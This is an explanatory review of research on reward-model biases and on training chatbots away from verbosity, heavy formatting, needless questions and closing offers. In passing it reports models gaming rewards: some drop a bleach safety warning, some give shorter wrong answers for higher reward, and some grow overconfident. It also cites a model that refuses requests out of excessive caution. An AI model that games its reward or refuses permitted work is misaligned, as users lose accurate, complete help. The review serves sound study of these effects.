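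To see where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one reply had a list, raters chose that reply 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference alone would give a list a score of about .64. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%, which implies a score of only .18.

The preference for length is harder to explain, because the reward models probably didn't just copy a liking for long replies from raters. Length had about the same correlation with raters' choices in the training data as in the experiment, where people usually chose the shorter version. The models may have learned to use length as a sign of completeness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −.12 for people and .36 for a reward model.

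### Correcting one bias

The correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds training pairs in which the feature loses. The researchers took pairs where neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model to still score the other reply higher. In the earlier example, adding 40 such pairs would leave lists with 70 wins and 70 losses, and a reward model whose only input was whether a reply contained a list would score lists at zero. Adding 100 pairs instead of 40 would lower the score to −.62, so the model would penalise lists.

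The next table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last column is the change in how often the reward models disagreed with people.

| Feature corrected | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
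| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For length and structure, the two features closest to the five habits, the change could be due to chance. Before the correction, the models already favoured structure about as much as people did, so there was little to correct and the method probably overcorrected.

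Bharadwaj and colleagues did not report whether correcting one feature changed the reward models' choices on the other four. They did correct length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 examples for each. The preference for longer replies fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, about as far as it had with 1,000 examples for length alone. The jargon and vagueness examples may have helped reduce the length bias, or the 500 length examples may have been enough on their own.

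Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for such side effects by training a small Llama chat model against a reward model and subtracting up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in a reply. At the highest penalty, replies averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. The model's stated confidence rose from .80 to .84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from .56 to .41. Training without the penalty changed neither. The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, so correcting one bias affected only some other behaviours. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low.

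They did not count offers, questions or headings, but the length penalty applies to all three. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a 15-token offer incurs a penalty of 1.2 points, so the model should drop it unless it raises the reward model's score by more than that. Replacing a 200-token answer with a 15-token question reduces the penalty by nearly 15 points. The penalty could therefore make offers rarer and questions more common.

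### Current reward models

Reward models' preference for longer answers has partly reversed since the earlier studies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wordier version of it (477 words on average) and a wrong answer. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is wordier.

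An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, usually chose the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was shorter. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the length bias from their training data. Three of the five models belong to a newer generation of the Skywork series. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on earlier data from that series. But the two tests are quite different, since Fein and colleagues use worked mathematics, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests length with general questions from users.

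Reward models that penalise wordiness can therefore still have other biases. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Clarifying questions also express uncertainty, so reward models might penalise them for a similar reason, but Fein and colleagues did not test this.

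Other recent work also separates the biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as four different features. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on real votes in which people rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favoured only visible effort would get all of these pairs wrong.

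### Judging questions and offers from one turn

A clarifying question usually helps only once the user has answered it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that raters undervalue these questions because they see a single response without the conversation that follows.

Suppose ten raters judge replies to a question about football, where six mean American football and four mean soccer. A reply that assumes American football gives six raters the answer they wanted. A clarifying question doesn't immediately give anyone an answer, so it will probably lose. If the raters can respond to the clarifying question and see the next reply, all ten may get the answer they wanted, and the clarifying question should win.

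Zhang and colleagues trained small models on comparisons of this second kind, using simulated users. When a question and a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer counted as better, which discouraged needless questions. These models scored 4–5% higher than models trained on ordinary comparisons on F1, a measure of how well their answers covered the different users' meanings. In a further test, models trained this way were about 3% more accurate in deciding when to ask.

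The test questions came from AmbigQA, which Su and Cardie also used to show that chat models rarely ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The experiment shows that the way developers collect comparisons can change how a model asks clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues speculate that existing models seldom ask because of single-turn ratings, but the experiment doesn't show this.

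Rating data gives this explanation some support. Movva and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and found that replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions had a win rate 7 percentage points higher, holding length constant. The result is a correlation, and the raters may have been right to reject many of the questions.

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, asked people about questions more directly by having 50 participants compare a direct answer, an ordinary question that clarified the task or kept the conversation going, and a question meant to provoke further thought. Participants most often preferred the direct answer, although the researchers had deliberately included many prompts where a question might help. Participants were more receptive to questions when the user wanted advice or creative help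 than when the user wanted an explanation.

Yet participants more often said that the thought-provoking question would make them want to continue. Training on ratings might therefore discourage such questions, while training on how long people kept talking might encourage them, even if the data came from the same people.

Closing offers have the same problem as questions, because a rater who sees one reply can't tell whether the user would accept. The nearest available measure comes from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*. They used a language model to label 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a public site where visitors vote between two models' replies. For each trait they calculated

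$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance},$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one reply shows more of the trait, and $\kappa$ is 1 if voters always chose that reply, 0 if they did so half the time and −1 if they never did.

| Trait | Strength in Arena votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | .17 |
| More verbose | .16 |
| More examples | .10 |
| More confident statements | .10 |
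| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −.05 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −.03 |

The value for follow-up questions is reliably below zero (−.04 to −.02). It is small, but voters could still dislike these questions considerably. If only a tenth of the pairs differed on this trait, $\kappa$ would be −.3, and voters would have chosen the reply without the question in 65% of those pairs. The category also mixes clarifying questions with offers such as "Would you like me to…?", and it misses offers that aren't questions. Still, nothing in the data suggests that voters like either habit.

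### Whether a taste for effort explains the habits

Raters in the Arena votes favoured long, structured answers but not closing offers, which suggests that they do not reward everything that looks like effort. Length and structure also seem to appeal to them separately. In Arena data that excluded questions with objectively correct answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points at a fixed length.

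A preference for replies that look complete fits the votes better. It would favour structure, examples and confidence, and count against questions and admissions of doubt. A single preference would therefore encourage some of the habits and discourage others. It would also fit the earlier comparison of five models, in which those that asked more questions wrote less.

That account does not explain offers or planning. Offers might come from example dialogues, or from training that rewards longer conversations, a possibility raised in the LessWrong post on ChatGPT's teasers. None of these studies measured whether raters like a model to announce its own plan. In one dataset, replies that emphasised actionable steps had a win rate 17 points higher, but the steps were for the user to take.

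One pair of models suggests that several habits can rise together. Findeis and colleagues compared Meta's released version of Llama 4 Maverick with the experimental version that appeared on Chatbot Arena at about the same time. On a scale where 1 means the Arena version always showed more of a trait, it scored .97 for verbosity, .96 for bold and italic text, and .95 for actively engaging with the user. Meta may have tuned that version to win votes. If so, the tuning increased length and formatting together, and possibly questions and offers too, since these are ways to engage a user. But the study does not establish how Meta trained either version.

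The preference for verbosity also varies by type of rater. In the MultiPref dataset, its strength was .30 to .32 among experts, .37 among non-experts and .38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Two companies using the same prompts and candidate replies but different raters could therefore teach their models to favour length to different degrees.

### What a common training source would imply

Even if one reward model shaped all five habits, the chat model would not need a single internal disposition. Preference training often rewards high-scoring replies while penalising departures from the starting model. As Lamparth and colleagues set out, the ideal result is

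$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of writing reply $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model's, and $r$ is the reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets training change the model more.

Suppose the starting model uses lists in 20% of its replies and makes offers in 20%, independently of each other. The reward model gives .85 for a list, as before, and −.41 for an offer. It would learn the score for offers if raters chose the reply without an offer 60% of the time. If the two scores add, the trained models behave as follows.

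| | Replies with a list | Replies with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 37% | 14% |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 58% | 10% |

Lists and offers remain independent within each model, but across the three models, those that use more lists make fewer offers. If raters had liked both, the two habits would have risen together across models because companies applied the reward model with different strength, even if the habits had nothing else in common.

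The formula describes an ideal outcome but not how a neural network reaches it. Training might strengthen one internal pattern that increases length, lists and other signs of completeness together, or it might change each habit separately. Preference data can't show which of these happened.

Developers would have to train a chat model and count all five habits in its replies to find out what a change to the comparisons does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot tell from any score on a fixed set of comparisons whether a correction has merely moved the bias elsewhere, because that depends on the replies the trained model writes. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had only moved.

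## How the habits are trained away

The most direct way to test whether the habits share one disposition is to train a model against one of them and then measure how often the other four occur. These may become less frequent, stay the same or become more frequent, as when a model gives a shorter answer and then offers to continue. Few published experiments can distinguish these outcomes, because most focus on the targeted habit and on whether the answers are still correct.

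Many methods for training these habits away use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

### When an incomplete answer wins

The simplest way to shorten answers is to charge for each token. If a reward model scores an answer's quality at $Q$ and the answer has $n$ tokens, the reward is

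$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a user asks how to clean mould off bathroom tiles with bleach. A complete answer includes a warning not to mix bleach with other cleaning products. The table gives invented quality scores for four answers and the reward each would earn as the penalty grows.

| | Tokens | Quality | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.2 |
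|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer plus background | 200 | 1.0 | 1.00 | .60 | .00 | −1.40 |
| Complete answer | 120 | 1.0 | 1.00 | .76 | .40 | −.44 |
| Instructions, then an offer of safety advice | 50 | .8 | .80 | .70 | .55 | .20 |
| Instructions only | 40 | .7 | .70 | .62 | .50 | .22 |

A small penalty removes the background and keeps the warning. Once λ passes about .29, the highest-scoring answer leaves out the warning and offers to supply it, so a proactive offer replaces the extra length. Above 1, it drops the offer too. These thresholds also assume that the reward model scores the instructions higher with the warning. If it didn't, any penalty would favour leaving the warning out.

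*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a case in which the length penalty was too large. Llama 3.2 1B received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and every token in any answer, right or wrong, reduced the reward by .005. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its average answer shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens within 50 training steps, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. But its average reward rose from .147 (.539 − .392) to .209 (.356 − .147). With any penalty above about .0037 per token, the shorter, less accurate answers would have had the higher average reward.

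### Penalties that protect correct answers

Newer methods try to stop a short failure from scoring higher than a long success. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) penalises only successful attempts for length, and never by more than .3. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, even the longest success still scores .7. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so an answer with zero reward gains nothing by being short. They report much less growth in length, with performance comparable to ordinary GRPO. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses quality alone to decide which answers to reinforce, then gives the shorter ones a limited bonus.

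None of these rules guarantees that the bleach warning stays in. The instructions without it score .7, which may well count as a success, and they can also receive the bonus for brevity if most other attempts score lower.

In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that the form of the length penalty is not the main problem. They used the crudest penalty, which cuts the answer off at a fixed length, and improved other parts of the training instead. They claim to have reduced output length by over 70% while exceeding the accuracy of all earlier baselines.

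Much of the text such methods remove is reasoning written before the answer, and a lot of it may be unnecessary on easy problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can still solve GSM8K problems with 90% less reasoning. *APR* (2026) penalises redundant parts of the reasoning rather than its total length, which should make the loss of useful steps less likely.

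These results cover only length and accuracy. They show that a model can reason less and still be right, but they don't show that excessive planning has fallen, because reasoning also includes calculation and checking. They also don't show whether the same model asks fewer questions or makes fewer offers.

### Reasoning, answers and stopping

Even the lengths of a model's reasoning and its answers can change separately. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), training without a length penalty left the reasoning about as long as before, while the answers grew rapidly. With the penalty, the reasoning grew and the answers were shorter than without it. A single tendency to write too much would not easily produce that pattern, although the model may have moved some of its work from the answer into the reasoning.

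Training can also make a model fail to stop after it has answered. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers built a chat model for a company's internal use. They first trained it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and its answers on one benchmark grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. They tried favouring shorter replies in the pairs, then switched to GRPO with a reward model as the only source of reward. The switch made the problem worse, because the model learned to write further questions and answer them. The developers then added a penalty based on the length of another model's answer to the same prompt, and a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model.

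*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that when models were trained on legal and financial questions without an effective penalty for departing from the starting model, their answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers hit the 5,000-token limit before they were complete. In another run, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Limits on how far a model may drift from its starting point therefore matter for preventing answers that are too short as well as too long.

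### What else a length penalty changes

When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, as described earlier, their model became more confident and less accurate on open factual questions. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy widened from .25 to .41, while its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the training successful.

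They also prove that the same correction to the same reward model can work, overcorrect or shift the problem to another behaviour, depending on the chat model being trained. Finding no spillover in one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another's.

Training away one of the five habits may also introduce a problem that isn't among them. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Miao and colleagues in which a model trained with a length penalty refused requests out of excessive caution, though Miao and colleagues did not compare its refusals with those of an unpenalised model. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) checks models with compressed reasoning for safety and for invented answers to questions that the supplied text can't answer. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) tests whether a length penalty makes a model always choose the shorter of two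 equivalent phrasings, whereas people vary their choice with context. If it does, terse answers could be harder to read as well as less complete.

A correlation between two behaviours in finished models may not predict whether changing one through training also changes the other. Lamparth and colleagues analysed replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In their training experiment, however, a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, though the correlation suggested an increase. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured sycophancy differently, by whether the model abandoned an answer when challenged. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training will reduce headings and offers together just because they appear together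 in replies.

### Rewards that look beyond the next reply

A length penalty may make questions more common, but it doesn't teach a model which ones to ask. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over the simulated continuations, of

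$$S - \min(\lambda T,\, 1) + I,$$

where $S$ is success at the task, $T$ the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $I$ a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how engaging the conversation is.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained in this way to help with documents, code and mathematics. On documents, its output fell from 2,490 tokens per conversation to 2,000, and its interactivity score doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100. In mathematics, its output fell from 3,400 tokens to 2,370, and interactivity rose from 44 to 60. In one coding example, the original model removed common words from a text, which the user hadn't requested, and its final program was wrong. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first, and its program passed every test.

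This result shows that developers can push length and questioning in opposite directions in one model. It doesn't show that the habits naturally trade off, because the researchers built the trade-off into the reward, which penalizes token use and favors interactivity. The interactivity rating might also encourage unneeded offers, since offers, like questions, invite the user to respond.

In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. A version that researchers had only prompted to ask questions was slower than either, and one participant complained that it kept repeating its questions. The trained model had a milder form of the same fault, as one participant said it asked for information they had already given.

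### Teaching a model when to ask

Wu and colleagues also tested the model they had trained on coding by asking it questions about a passage of text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification about three times as often as the original model, whether or not the question was ambiguous, and was only slightly more selective about when to ask.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, gives a bonus of .3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It subtracts .3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus beyond the reward for a good answer. The value of a question is

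$$\log P(y \mid \text{with the user's reply}) - \log P(y \mid \text{without it}),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $P$ the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives it. A question earns more if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely.

The next table shows how often models asked for clarification. The first two rows come from the passage questions and the last three from questions about financial tables.

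| | When the request was ambiguous | When it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after CollabLLM training | 53% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, told to choose between asking and answering | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 3B after CIGAsk training | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after CIGAsk training | 87% | 26% |

CIGAsk made the 7B model much more selective about asking questions than a prompt did. Without the bonus for deciding when to ask, the model asked far fewer questions about ambiguous requests. Removing the reward for a question's value lowered the quality of the answers that followed. So even within this one habit, developers can change when a model asks separately from how well it asks.

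Most of the trained model's questions may still be unnecessary, because only 16% of the requests in the financial dataset are ambiguous. Out of every 100 requests, the model would ask questions about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. The same problem would arise in any product where most requests are clear.

Simulated users may make needless questions look useful. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 models on questions with only one meaning, which needed no clarification. A model that always answered directly scored 31.2, while one that always asked a clarifying question first scored 42.9. The simulated user had access to the correct answer, and its replies probably contained hints, even though the researchers discarded any that stated the answer. A real user who asks a factual question usually can't give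 such hints. If hints make asking score higher, the rule of preferring a direct answer when both do equally well won't prevent needless questions.

The selective model trained from Llama 2 asked a clarifying question in 56% of cases. Its decisions matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be correct, at 61.9% against 55.4%. A model may reasonably ask because it is unsure of the answer rather than of what the user meant, but the user will still find some of those clarifying questions pointless.

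*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar reward to agents' questions. Such experiments mainly measure question-asking and the accuracy of the final answer. The tests by Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also use short factual answers, which leave little room for headings, plans or offers, so researchers would probably not notice any spillover to those habits.

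### Teaching a model when to stay silent

In ordinary chat a model has to reply to every message, but in a group conversation it can stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trains a model to stay silent by producing a special token, and measures how often it does so when it should. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger dataset of about 217,000 decisions from 16,000 synthetic conversations among two to six people and an AI model.

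Models that learned from these examples missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. This may be because the AI model speaks in only about 14% of the examples, so a model that never spoke would be right about 86% of the time. Nama and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with different penalties for interrupting and for missing a useful contribution, and the share of missed contributions fell to between 19% and 22%. A model that spoke at every turn would miss none, so a developer has to weigh this gain against any increase in interruptions.

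One version of the *DiscussLLM* dataset replaces everything the AI model says with a single token meaning "speak". A model trained on it learns when to contribute but not how to write a reply, so it can't show whether training on timing also changes the use of headings or offers. *DiscussLLM* also tests a small classifier that decides when to call on a larger model. A developer could use such a classifier to reduce interruptions without retraining the larger model, whether or not the habits share a cause inside it. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) instead has one small model judge the timing and wording together, because a hint is useful only when one is needed.

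A similar method might reduce closing offers in ordinary chat. The model could learn to end its turn as soon as the answer is complete, with separate penalties for stopping too soon and for carrying on.

### Learning from examples

Developers can also fine-tune a model on example replies that show the behaviour they want, without any reward. This can change a model's style but seems to teach judgement poorly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on conversations that included clarifying questions, but the models asked none in the tests until they had also been through reinforcement learning. In *CollabLLM*, fine-tuning on conversations chosen for their high rewards worked better. It shortened the document conversations to 2,210 tokens and raised interactivity to 68, about half the effect of the best version of the method.

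Developers can encourage brevity by choosing concise examples or by balancing the preference data so that longer replies don't win more often. Lamparth and colleagues note that balancing has lowered quality in some earlier studies. Those studies didn't measure other features of the replies, so it isn't clear whether the models lost useful detail or developed a different fault.

Researchers seem to have paid less attention to training models for plain formatting than for length. Fine-tuning on replies without headings and lists should make both rarer, but the choice of examples could easily spoil a test of whether the other four habits change too. If the plain examples are also shorter and end without an offer, the model learns three changes at once. Researchers would need pairs of examples that differ only in format, with the same content, length, questions and offers. They could train one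 copy of a model on the plain versions and another on the structured versions, then compare the other four habits in the two copies.

### What OpenAI claims for its 2026 models

OpenAI's release notes don't provide a test of spillover either. The company claims its May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced length, needless questions and formatting together, but doesn't say whether it trained against one of these habits or all three. The reductions would be evidence of spillover only if the training had targeted a single habit.
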